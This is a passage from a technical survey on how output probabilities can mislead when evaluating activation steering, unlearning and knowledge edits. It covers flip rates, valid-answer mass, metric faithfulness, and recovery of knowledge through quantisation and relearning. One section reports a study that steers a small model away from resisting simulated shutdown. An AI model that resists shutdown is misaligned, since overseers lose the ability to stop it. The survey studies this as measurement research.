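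$$\frac{\text{cases that change from tool to no tool}}{\text{cases in which the unsteered model calls a tool}}$$

and their injection flip rate measures the opposite change in the same way.

The log-probability margin also records the strength of the preference. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, subtracted the logit of the option without the behaviour from the logit of the option with it:

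$$m = z_+ - z_- = \log\frac{p_+}{p_-}$$

They measured the margin at seven steering strengths and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope steerability, which is the change in margin per unit of strength. Other researchers rescale the two probabilities to sum to one, which gives the behaviour a conditional probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin.

Researchers usually have another language model grade free text. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol score each answer from 0 to 4 without telling it which model wrote the answer or how that model had been steered.

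### When a flip misleads

Suppose a model chooses between an unwanted option and an acceptable one. The table shows three invented results of steering.

| Probability of the unwanted option | Choice flips? | Unwanted answers avoided per 100 samples | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.45 | Yes | 15 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 to 0.55 | No | 40 | 2.74 |
| 0.999 to 0.98 | No | 1.9 | 3.01 |

Judging by the top token counts a fall in the unwanted option's probability from 0.60 to 0.45 as a success and a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 as no effect, although the second fall prevents far more unwanted answers. Even at 0.45, the model still picks the unwanted option in almost half of samples. Neither result would satisfy a developer whose target rate is 5%.

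The margin has the opposite weakness, because it falls most in the last row, where users would hardly notice a difference. Margins are useful for comparing how strongly different vectors push the model, but a developer who wants to know how often the behaviour will occur needs the probabilities.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, found a near tie in a real model. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards short-sighted choices with Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which builds its vector by averaging differences in activations. The prompt offered a new car now or a better one in a year, and ended "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". The steered model continued with "latter", the option to wait, so the steering seemed to have failed.

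But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and "shorter" and "short" together had another 0.16. Words that begin a short-sighted answer therefore had more than half of the probability, whereas none of the unsteered model's ten most probable words clearly began one. This is only one prompt, but it shows that a single greedy answer can hide a large effect.

The cut-off at one half also distorts comparisons between steering strengths. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, a 2025 study of the Big Five personality traits, the share of extraverted statements the model chose changed in steps as the strength rose smoothly. An evaluator who tested only one strength would find little effect just below a step and a large effect just above it.

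### Prompts that move the wrong way

An average margin can rise while many individual margins fall. Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets and calculated steerability for each prompt separately. In several datasets, steering moved the model away from the intended behaviour on almost half of the prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) later compared seven types of prompt for building the vectors. All seven worked on average, but the effect varied widely between test samples and was often the opposite of the one intended.

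Some of the variation in Tan and colleagues' results came from the layout of the questions. Steering worked better in some datasets when the behaviour was option A, and in others when it was option B. Whether the behaviour was matched to "Yes" or "No" also made a difference. The researchers had balanced these layouts in the data they used to build the vectors, but the differences remained. An evaluator who always puts the behaviour under the same letter may partly be measuring how easily the vector moves the model towards that letter.

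Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, subtracts wrong-direction flips from correct ones. AntiPaSTO is a steering method that learns an adjustment to some of a model's weight matrices, which the user can apply in either direction. Clark trained it on pairs of sentences containing "honest" or "dishonest", then tested it on 1,360 yes-or-no moral dilemmas and 40 control questions about things like arithmetic and favourite colours. Clark's summary score, Steering F1, uses

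$$\text{net} = \max(0,\ \text{correct flips} - \text{wrong flips})$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{net}}{\text{net} + \text{control flips}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{net}}{\text{target questions}}$$

A method that reverses more answers in the wrong direction than in the right one therefore scores zero. The score also gives more weight to flips of answers about which the unsteered model was confident. These are the unweighted flip rates for Gemma-3-1B, with the summary score in the last column:

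| Method | Honesty answers flipped | Flipped the wrong way | Control answers flipped | Steering F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% | 31.2 |
| Prompting the model to be honest or dishonest | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% | 4.5 |
| Adding a simple steering vector | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

AntiPaSTO rarely pushed honesty answers the wrong way, but it flipped a larger share of the control answers (almost half) than of the honesty answers. Its Steering F1 is nearly seven times that of prompting, so a reader who saw only that score could miss how many control answers changed.

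Some control flips may be harmless, since a small change is enough to flip the answer when a model gives two colours nearly equal probability. Margins can help to check this. On a larger model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, reversing the direction of steering moved the average log-odds on honesty questions from −0.2 to 0.6. The average log-odds of correct arithmetic answers moved slightly further, from −0.3 to 0.7, so the method did not isolate honesty on that model.

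### Probability outside the two options

Steering can also move probability away from both options. In this invented example, two steering vectors produce the same conditional preference:

| | Unwanted option | Acceptable option | Anything else | Unwanted option's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 60% |
| Vector 1 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 45% |
| Vector 2 | 0.045 | 0.055 | 0.90 | 45% |

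With Vector 2, the model gives neither answer 90% of the time. The flip rate, the margin and the conditional probability are the same for both vectors, because all three depend only on the ratio between the options. The raw probability of the unwanted option is misleading too. Its fall from 0.57 to 0.045 looks like a great success, even though the 90% of responses that give neither answer could be refusals, gibberish or the unwanted behaviour in different words.

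An evaluator can detect this by also reporting the valid-answer mass, the total probability of the permitted answers. It is 0.95 for Vector 1 and 0.10 for Vector 2.

Pres and colleagues saw a similar effect with complete answers. They had GPT-4 write continuations showing a behaviour and its opposite, then measured how steering changed the log-likelihood of each group. Steering towards short-sightedness made the far-sighted continuations less likely, as intended, but also made the short-sighted ones slightly less likely. The margin between the two groups still improved because the far-sighted continuations lost more log-likelihood.

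The risk seems to grow with steering strength. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, added concept vectors to four models and tracked where the extra probability went. While the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the increase went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most probable. In Llama and Mistral, much more of the increase went to other tokens once stronger steering damaged fluency. But 2.5% of a 128,000-token vocabulary is 3,200 tokens, so even fluent text doesn't guarantee that the probability stays on two answer letters.

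### A shutdown test that tracks valid answers

In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) made valid-answer mass a condition for steering. The model read simulated shutdown scenarios and chose between STOP, which accepts the shutdown, and KEEP, which leaves the process running. The options were labelled A and B, and the model saw each scenario with them in both orders.

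Davaripour found the steering direction by calculating which change in activations would most increase the logit of KEEP relative to STOP, then steered the opposite way. A classifier first decided whether a prompt was about shutdown. If it was, and the model preferred KEEP, the procedure tried five strengths in increasing order and accepted the first that met three conditions:

- The choice changed from KEEP to STOP.
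- The conditional probability of KEEP fell.
- The valid-answer mass stayed at or above 0.5 and fell by no more than 0.02.

If no steering strength met all the conditions, the model's original output stood. With only two options, a change of choice already means that the conditional probability of KEEP has fallen below one half, so only the condition on valid-answer mass adds real protection. That condition would reject Vector 2. None of the conditions requires a large fall in the probability of KEEP, so a change from 0.51 to 0.49 could pass.

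Very few interventions passed. Among prompts that the classifier had correctly flagged and where the model preferred KEEP, the procedure changed the model's answer on 2 of 39 in the validation set and 2 of 84 in the held-out set. Across all the held-out shutdown prompts, the share that the model answered with STOP rose from 39.6% to 40.6%. All four changes were in scenarios about shutting down the model itself, and in each the model had already preferred STOP when the options were in the other order. This suggests that steering changed answers where the model's preference for KEEP was already weak.

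No choice changed on the control prompts. But the classifier flagged only 8 of the 96 held-out control scenarios, so the other 88 were never eligible for steering. The result is therefore better evidence about the classifier and the conditions than about how selective the steering direction is.

Four changed answers are too few to estimate a reliable rate for this 0.8-billion-parameter model, let alone a larger one. Davaripour also points out that trying five strengths gives the procedure several chances to succeed, and that a fair comparison would give another method the same number of attempts. The model picked letters in invented scenarios and never controlled a real process. The study is more useful as an example of how to measure steering than as evidence that steering can prevent shutdown resistance.

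Clark also reports Pmass, which was 0.95 for AntiPaSTO and 0.99 for the simple vector. Clark defines it in one place as how much probability steering moved and in another as the probability mass at the two steering settings. The simple vector flipped no answers, so 0.99 is hard to interpret as the amount of probability moved. It makes more sense as the mass remaining on "Yes" and "No", in which case AntiPaSTO kept nearly all of the probability on valid answers.

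### Scoring complete answers

Answer options can be longer than a single letter. Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, steered a 7-billion-parameter model that looks at photographs of earthquake-damaged buildings and rates them green (safe to enter), yellow (restricted) or red (unsafe). Zhou added the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each rating, then rescaled the three results to sum to one. This avoids extracting a rating from free text, where a steered model might change its wording without changing its judgement, or might not give a clear rating. The rescaling hides the valid-answer mass, but an evaluator could recover it by adding the three original probabilities.

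The unsteered model rated 10 of 37 unsafe buildings red. Zhou then added a direction that separates the model's activations on frightening photographs from those on neutral ones. The steered model rated 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings red, but it also rated 10 of the 28 other buildings red, up from none.

To find out whether the model had become better at recognising damage or just quicker to say "unsafe", Zhou used signal detection theory. For a hit rate $H$ and a false-alarm rate $F$, it calculates

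$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A higher $d'$ means that the model separates unsafe buildings from the rest more accurately, and a higher $c$ means that it needs more evidence before it says "unsafe". Steering lowered $c$ from 1.35 to −0.16, but it also lowered $d'$ from 1.52 to 1.03. The model had become more willing to say "unsafe" and somewhat worse at telling which buildings were. Recall alone would have suggested a large improvement.

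Zhou also reports the Brier loss, which measures the error across all three probabilities, and expected calibration error. With the dataset's own descriptions of the damage, the unsteered model had a Brier loss of 0.416 and a calibration error of 0.132. With descriptions the model wrote itself, these rose to 0.926 and 0.334. A Brier loss of 0.926 is worse than the 0.667 a model would get by giving each rating a probability of one third. Both pairs of figures come from unsteered models, so they don't show whether steering improved or damaged calibration.

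### Do forced choices predict free text?

Two-option scores are at least repeatable. Raj used CAA on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, choosing the settings on one set of questions and testing them on another. The 109 settings raised the conditional probability of the intended option by an average of 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second, and the rank correlation between the increases on the two sets was 0.945. Random directions that disturbed unrelated predictions by the same KL divergence had almost no effect, so the change did not come from disruption alone.

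Free text was less consistent. Raj gave each model 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, and the judge scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Steered to reduce it | No steering | Steered to increase it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Invented facts | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

For flattery, the forced-choice results correctly predicted the direction of both changes. For refusal, only the reduction worked. Steering against invented facts made them slightly more common in free text. Raj didn't check the judge's scores against human ratings, so the small differences are uncertain.

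The averages also leave out some of the worst outputs. Raj discarded 12 of 288 sets of answers because at least one answer in each was still unfinished at the 4,096-token limit. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven of them when Raj was steering it to refuse less. A two-option question can't reveal this failure because the evaluator reads only one token.

Pres and colleagues had already found a mismatch when they steered a model to be more corrigible, or willing to accept correction. They asked whether it would authorise a change to its tone. The model chose "Yes, I authorize this change" when the question listed options, but without them it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, a 2026 study of steering across different tasks, likewise found that some traits did not come through effectively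 in generated text. *Sweep Less, Steer More*, a 2026 paper on choosing steering settings, notes that in real use steering has to hold for a whole response instead of a single answer token, which plausibly explains these results.

Steering can still change what a model does after it generates a long text. Esakkiraja and colleagues steered two reasoning models and recorded whether they called a tool after reasoning. At the highest strength, Qwen3-4B dropped 49% of its tool calls on one benchmark and made new ones in 62% of the cases where it had previously made none. For GLM-Z1-9B, the figures were 11% and 21%. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the changes. The researchers did not compare these changes with forced-choice scores, so the results don't show whether a forced choice would have predicted them.

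Even when steering changes the action a model generates, the new action needs checking. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but its only available tool was for setting the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play the song. The steered model set the volume to 100, which counts as a successful flip to using a tool even though it didn't fulfil the request.

The size of the intervention may help explain why steering that changes a model's answer doesn't always change its free text. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the typical change in activations when the models were shown correct examples of the same task.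 Vectors the size of that typical change had little effect. Steering this strong might raise the probability of one answer without preparing the model to continue in the same way, but this is a conjecture because Shih and colleagues did not test long answers.

Raj's free-text test also used greedy decoding, with one answer per prompt and setting, so it can't show how often a steered model flatters the user in sampled answers. Repeated sampling would measure that rate, but detecting even a fairly large change takes many samples. With 100 answers before steering and 100 after, a fall in flattering answers from 60% to 45% on a single prompt is only about twice its standard error.

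## What output probabilities cannot show

A model's output probabilities measure how likely it is to give each answer, but they don't directly measure what knowledge it still stores after an edit. This matters if someone with access to the weights could recover the old knowledge. When researchers tested how well different metrics detect stored knowledge, two of the best depended only on top tokens, and both outperformed raw probability.

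### A test for the metrics themselves

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 60 versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU's invented authors, 20 of whom made up the forget set. Thirty versions learned about those 20 authors and thirty did not. A metric might separate the two groups just by detecting TOFU's question-and-answer format, so the researchers varied the training data. Models in the first group learned about the 20 authors from TOFU's own answers, from paraphrases or from biographies. Models in the second group were trained without the forget set, or with wrong answers to the same questions or biographies of celebrities in its place. The models in each group also differed in learning rate and length of training.

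Dorna and colleagues call a metric faithful if it gives higher scores to the models with the knowledge. They measure this by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random model with the knowledge scores higher than a random model without it. If $m(P_i)$ and $m(N_j)$ are the scores of the models with and without the knowledge, then, ties aside,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{30 \times 30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\sum_{j=1}^{30} \mathbb{I}\left[m(P_i) > m(N_j)\right]$$

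A useless metric would score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, did best with 0.95. Extraction strength scored 0.92, exact memorisation 0.90 and raw probability 0.82. Extraction strength therefore put about 828 of the 900 pairs in the right order, and raw probability about 738.

### Extraction strength and exact memorisation

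Knowledge editing uses a teacher-forced matching score, the share of the new answer's tokens that the model ranks first. Exact memorisation is the same score applied to the old answer, so a low value after unlearning is good.

Extraction strength measures how much of the old answer the evaluator has to give away before the model can finish it:

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{T}$$

where $T$ is the answer's length in tokens and $k$ is the smallest number of opening tokens after which greedy decoding reproduces the rest exactly. Greedy decoding reproduces the rest only if every remaining token is the top prediction, so extraction strength is the length of the unbroken run of matches at the end of the answer, divided by $T$. It can never exceed exact memorisation, which counts all the matches. If a model misses the first and sixth tokens of a ten-token answer, its exact memorisation is 0.8 and its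 extraction strength is 0.4.

Both metrics therefore use the probabilities only to find the top token. They also use teacher forcing, which gives the model part of the old answer. Teacher forcing inflates the success rate of a knowledge edit, but here it can bring out knowledge that the greedy answer to a question would not reveal.

Top-token metrics did not all beat raw probability. ROUGE, the overlap between the model's generated text and the old answer, got only 0.79.

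### Why raw probability does worse

A likely reason for the result is that a sentence's probability depends on its wording as well as its facts, though Dorna and colleagues don't explain the result in detail. "Raw probability" here is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and most tokens in TOFU's full-sentence answers carry no information about the fact.

Suppose an answer has eight tokens of standard phrasing followed by two that state the fact. One hypothetical model learned the fact from a biography. It gives each phrasing token a probability of 0.6, each correct fact token 0.7, and each fact token of a wrong answer 0.05. A second model learned only wrong answers in TOFU's format. It gives each phrasing token 0.99 and each fact token 0.15, whether the answer is right or wrong, and it ranks some other token first at both fact positions.

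| | Knows the fact | Doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per token, correct answer | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Probability per token, wrong answer | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorisation | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Extraction strength | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Correct answer's share of the two probabilities | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Raw probability ranks the model that lacks the knowledge higher because that model assigns such high probability to the phrasing. The top-token metrics ignore how probable a token is once it ranks first, which removes much of this variation. The truth ratio in the last row, in the form Dorna and colleagues use, removes it by comparing two answers with the same phrasing.

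Two of their other results support this explanation. The probability of a paraphrased correct answer scored 0.71, the lowest of all twelve metrics. Truth ratio, which divides that probability by the combined probability of the same answer and a wrong one, scored highest. A membership-inference metric that checks whether the model's loss is lower on the forget set than on similar questions it was not trained on scored 0.93. Probabilities evidently contain the information needed to detect the knowledge, but an evaluator needs something to compare them with.

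The test is also weak evidence about leaks to users. Neither group includes an unlearned model, so the AUC doesn't measure how well a metric detects an answer that someone has tried to suppress. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and a metric can order models well without estimating how often any of them will reveal an answer. Each score is also an average over 400 questions. An average of thousands of yes-or-no results can show small differences between models, but a developer who wants to remove one dangerous fact has only a few such results. In the Eiffel Tower example, exact memorisation and extraction strength for "Paris" are zero in both Model A and Model B, although one model gives it a probability of 0.40 and the other 0.001.

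### The ranking in later studies

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026; not the group behind MUSE) repeated the faithfulness test with the same design. Exact memorisation no longer outperformed raw probability, but extraction strength still did.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* on a 7-billion-parameter model that takes both images and text. Raw probability beat truth ratio and did much better than multiple-choice accuracy or fill-in-the-blank tests, but the best metric was a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test against a retrained model.

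| Metric | Dorna and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.891 | – |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.817 | – |
| Raw probability | 0.82 | 0.816 | 0.924 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.947 | 0.814 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | – | – | 0.604 |
| Filling in blanks | – | – | 0.626 |
| Comparison with a retrained model | – | – | 0.991 |

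With 60 models, an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9 has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so chance could explain some of these differences. The image-and-text study also changed the model, the data and most of the metrics at once, so it can't show which change reversed the order. But it does rule out a general claim that top-token metrics detect knowledge better than probabilities do. The result that favours extraction strength has held up twice, both times on TOFU.

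### Quantisation

Developers often compress a model before deployment by rounding its weights to a small set of values. This rounding, called quantisation, can undo unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), one unlearning method left a model with 13% of its original knowledge of the books it was meant to forget. After quantisation, the model had about 89%.

*QUAIL* (2026) explains why. Rounding to $N$ bits divides the range of the weights into $2^N$ intervals of width

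$$\Delta = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^N}$$

and every weight in an interval gets the same value. If unlearning moves a weight by a distance $\delta$ smaller than $\Delta$, and the weight is equally likely to be anywhere in its interval, it stays in that interval with probability $1 - \delta/\Delta$. For weights between −1 and 1, the intervals are 0.125 wide at 4 bits. A change of 0.005 then disappears 96% of the time, compared with about 36% at 8 bits. If most of the changes disappear, the compressed model is nearly the same as a compressed copy of the original.

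The old answer's probability before compression can't show how much the edit changed the weights. But measuring the compressed model's outputs will show that the knowledge has returned, and tests should use the compressed model if that is the version users get.

Quantisation restores less of the unlearned knowledge when newer methods are used. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found some recovery on MUSE's news articles, where 4-bit quantisation raised the verbatim recall score by 4.69 points to 5.79 and the knowledge score by 9.43 points to 28.80. On the Harry Potter books, both scores fell slightly or stayed about the same. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reduced recovery by changing only about 0.1% of the model's parameters.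 Some unlearned models therefore fail when quantised, but this doesn't show that all unlearning is superficial.

### Relearning

A short round of further training can also bring knowledge back. Some recovery is expected when the training data contains the forgotten facts, since even a model that never knew them would learn them. The useful measurement is how much faster the unlearned model learns them than a model retrained without them.

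Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided the problem by retraining models on some of the unlearned facts and testing them on others that couldn't be guessed from the first set. For facts learned in pretraining, the models recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. The retraining data didn't contain the answers to the test, so the information must have survived in the weights. This is among the clearest evidence that unlearning can hide knowledge without removing it.

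Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning can look more robust when the model learned the facts in a separate round of fine-tuning. TOFU and MUSE both use facts taught that way, so success on them may overstate how well a method would remove knowledge learned in pretraining, the source of most dangerous knowledge.

### Is a stable metric a better metric?

Dorna and colleagues used quantisation and relearning to test the metrics as well as the models. They took roughly 400 unlearned models, dropped those that had lost more than 20% of their general performance, and kept those that the metric in question classed as unlearned. If $m$ is the score before a change and $m'$ the score after it, the metric's two robustness scores are

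$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m}{m'},\, 1\right), \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{m'_{\text{ret}} - m_{\text{ret}}}{m'_{\text{unl}} - m_{\text{unl}}},\, 1\right)$$

The first claim is about 4-bit quantisation and is refuted if quantising the model raises its score. The second is about one pass of training on the forget set and is refuted if that training raises the unlearned model's score more than it raises a retrained model's.

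| Metric | Quantisation | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Raw probability | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Probability of a paraphrase | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Raw probability's low quantisation score may reflect real changes that other metrics miss. Suppose compression doubles an old answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 without making any of its tokens the top prediction. The answer now leaks twice as often, so raw probability gets a $Q$ of 0.5, while exact memorisation doesn't change and gets 1. The formula can therefore give a higher score to a metric that misses a change. Dorna and colleagues guard against this by combining robustness with faithfulness, since a metric that never changed would be perfectly robust but not faithful. Extraction strength still comes first in the combined ranking.

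Lee and colleagues changed the formulas to penalise falls as well as rises, because compression can garble a model's text and lower its ROUGE score without removing any knowledge. The quantisation score for raw probability rose to 0.924, close to the 0.984 for exact memorisation. The choice of models may have contributed to this, because Dorna and colleagues tested quantisation only on models unlearned at a low learning rate, where the weight changes are small and compression undoes the most unlearning.

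### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues' own metric reads a model's internal activations. They call it the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), and it requires three models: the original, the unlearned one, and one retrained without the forget set. The idea is to copy activations from one model into another and see whether the old answer survives. For each question, the procedure is as follows:

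1. Pick out the words of the answer that state the fact, such as "historical fiction", and record the log-probability that the original model gives them after the correct preceding words.
2. Run the retrained model on the same text, copy its activations at one layer into the original model, and let the original model finish the calculation. Call the average fall in log-probability per token $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l$ for layer $l$. A large fall means that the original model's activations at that layer contain knowledge that the retrained model's lack.
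3. Keep only the layers where this fall exceeds 0.05.
4. Repeat the copying with the unlearned model to get $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$. If unlearning erased the knowledge, the fall should be as large as before. If the knowledge is still there, the original model can use it and the fall will be close to zero.
5. Cap each $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$ between zero and $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_l$, then divide the sum over layers by the sum for the retrained model:

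$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \min\left(\max\left(\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l,\, 0\right),\, \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l\right)}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l}$$

A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and a score of 1 means it is as absent as in the retrained model. The model's overall score is the average over questions.

UDS had a faithfulness of 0.971, the highest of the 20 metrics in the study. It has an advantage over raw probability because it uses a retrained model as a reference, and half of the faithfulness test is recognising models that lack the same knowledge as that model. But four membership-inference metrics that also used the retrained model scored at most 0.891, so the reference alone doesn't explain the result. Reading activations doesn't explain it alone either, since a measure of the similarity between two models' activations scored only 0.648. In another check, models that had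 never seen 10%, 50% and 100% of the forget set had UDS scores of 0.153, 0.496 and 1.

One model trained to answer "I don't know" had a UDS of 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for every other type, including names and book titles. For most questions, the model had learned to decline without losing the answer.

Output probabilities might have caught some of this. Another "I don't know" model had a UDS of 0.209 for an author's genre, "historical fiction". At the last layer, where the activations lead directly to the output, copying them lowered the log-probability of those words by only 0.436 per token, so each token kept about 65% of its original probability on average. Copying the retrained model's activations left 18%. An evaluator who only asked the question would have seen a refusal, but one who supplied the start of the sentence and read off the probability of the genre would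 probably have found most of the same leftover knowledge.

UDS requires a retrained model, which makes it impractical for most knowledge learned in pretraining. An evaluator without one can skip the second step and average the falls measured in the fourth. This ranked 150 unlearned models almost the same way as full UDS (a rank correlation of 0.994), but no fixed value of the average means "erased". Because of the cap, UDS also can't distinguish successful unlearning from overshooting. Lee and colleagues tested UDS only on TOFU.

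### Leakage from hidden states

Some stored knowledge may leave no trace at all in the output probabilities. The last step of a language model multiplies its final activations $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get the logits. Suppose there is a direction $v$ for which $Wv$ has the same value $\lambda$ for every token. Moving the activations by $t$ along $v$ then adds $t\lambda$ to every logit, and the softmax cancels it:

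$$\frac{e^{z_i + t\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + t\lambda}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A model could store information in $t$ without changing the next-token distribution, and no scoring rule or number of samples at that step would detect it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the work on leak@k, proves a more general version in which $Wv$ is only nearly constant. The proof shows that activations can differ while outputs stay nearly the same, but not that unlearning methods cause this.

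To test real models, researchers trained a small decoder on the activations at each layer, using 80% of the forget-set questions, and had it answer the other 20%. One MUSE question asks in what year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party. After unlearning with NPO, the model answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. On the biology questions from WMDP, three unlearning methods scored almost zero for harmful knowledge at the output, yet the decoders recovered a good deal of that knowledge from earlier layers.

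Reisizadeh and colleagues don't report results for decoders trained on a model that never saw the forget set, so some correct answers may be guesses or may come from what the decoder learned from the other 80% of the questions. Repeated sampling also exposed a large leak in the models' outputs. On the news articles, the NPO model's verbatim recall was only 0.3, but the highest-scoring of its 64 sampled answers averaged 90.9, compared with 96.4 before unlearning. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on single greedy answers, but weaker evidence that knowledge remains when the whole output distribution looks right.

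The researchers also propose training a model to defeat such decoders. After 75 steps of relearning on news articles, the verbatim recall of a model trained this way was 26.8, while the NPO model's rose to 41.5. But the new model's leak@64 score was still 80.6. The improvements stated in the paper's text are also larger than those in its tables.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Its measure of internal knowledge fell to the level for unknown facts after unlearning with NPO or RMU, although it stayed high when a model was merely hiding an answer. Lee and colleagues' results fall in between. The NPO and RMU models they selected as best overall had depth scores of 0.619 and 0.667, well above zero but below 0.77, the value that best separated models with and without the knowledge. Different ways of reading activations evidently detect different things,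 so a negative result from one doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone.

### Old facts that survive an edit

The evidence on knowledge editing is similar. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited three models with ROME and MEMIT. The edited models ranked the old fact above the new one in only 0% to 7.2% of cases. The researchers then removed a small part of the edited weights, the same part for every fact. Among edits not used to choose that part, the models again ranked the old fact higher in 68% to 82% of cases. In 60% to 78% of cases, the top answer was also the same as before the edit.

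Holmov and colleagues conclude that these editors suppress old facts instead of overwriting them. Removing one shared part of the weights restored many of those facts, which should not have happened if each edit had replaced a separate stored fact. The suppression seems to work through attention in later layers, which fits the earlier finding that edited models can revert in certain contexts. The result covers only two closely related editors, and it doesn't show that every trace of the old facts survived.

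We can't tell whether the old answer's probability would have given a warning, because the study doesn't report it. The 0% to 7.2% figure comes from a pairwise comparison. On GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability averaged 0.87 after ROME edits and 0.61 after MEMIT edits, so the old answer could still have had considerable probability after MEMIT. On Llama, the new answer averaged only about 0.0002, possibly because of how the researchers split the answers into tokens. The edits were easy to revert, but the old answer's probability before that could have been anywhere from almost zero to quite high.

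Restoring an answer doesn't always prove that the knowledge survived. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), which studies very small networks trained to stop reporting a feature of their input, points out that the restored output must also distinguish inputs with the feature from inputs without it. Holmov and colleagues' result meets a version of this requirement, because the models returned to many different old answers, each for the right question.

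### What a model says and what it stores

High probability on an old answer, compared with a suitable reference, is evidence of both a leak and stored knowledge. Low probability is evidence only that the model rarely gives that answer to the prompts tested. Output probabilities can therefore disprove a claim that knowledge is gone, but they can't prove it. Whether that matters depends on the claim:

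| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Users of a hosted model will rarely see the old answer | What the model says, with the deployed weights and settings |
| The model now gives the corrected fact | What the model says, including in answers that build on the fact |
| The developer has removed a person's data | What the model says and what it stores, compared with retraining |
| People who download the weights cannot easily restore the knowledge | What the model stores, and how fast it can relearn |

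Outsiders can change a hosted model's prompt but not its weights. Stored knowledge is then dangerous only if some prompt brings it out, so evaluators can test for the risk directly with well-chosen prompts and enough samples. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) likewise holds that suppressing outputs can protect against people who have only ordinary access to a model, but that protecting against people who have the weights also requires removing the information from the model's internals, which it calls an open problem.

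A low output probability is not enough to show that information has been deleted, because a model can give a person's address a negligible probability and still contain the address. *Position* argues that suppression changes the output distribution without meeting any criterion for deletion.

For open-weight models, even complete removal may not be enough, since anyone with suitable data can teach a model something it never knew. *DETER* (2026) tested this on models of up to 1 billion parameters, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It was harder to teach the subject to models trained to suppress it throughout pretraining than to models whose training data had been filtered to remove it, or to models unlearned with RMU after pretraining. A developer who releases weights therefore has to measure how much training it takes to produce the knowledge, because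 output probabilities measured before that training can't show this.

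## A measurement standard for claims of removal

When a developer claims that an edit has removed something from a model, an evaluator can test the claim in eight steps. The first three come before any testing, so that nobody can choose the claim, the reference or the prompts to suit the results.

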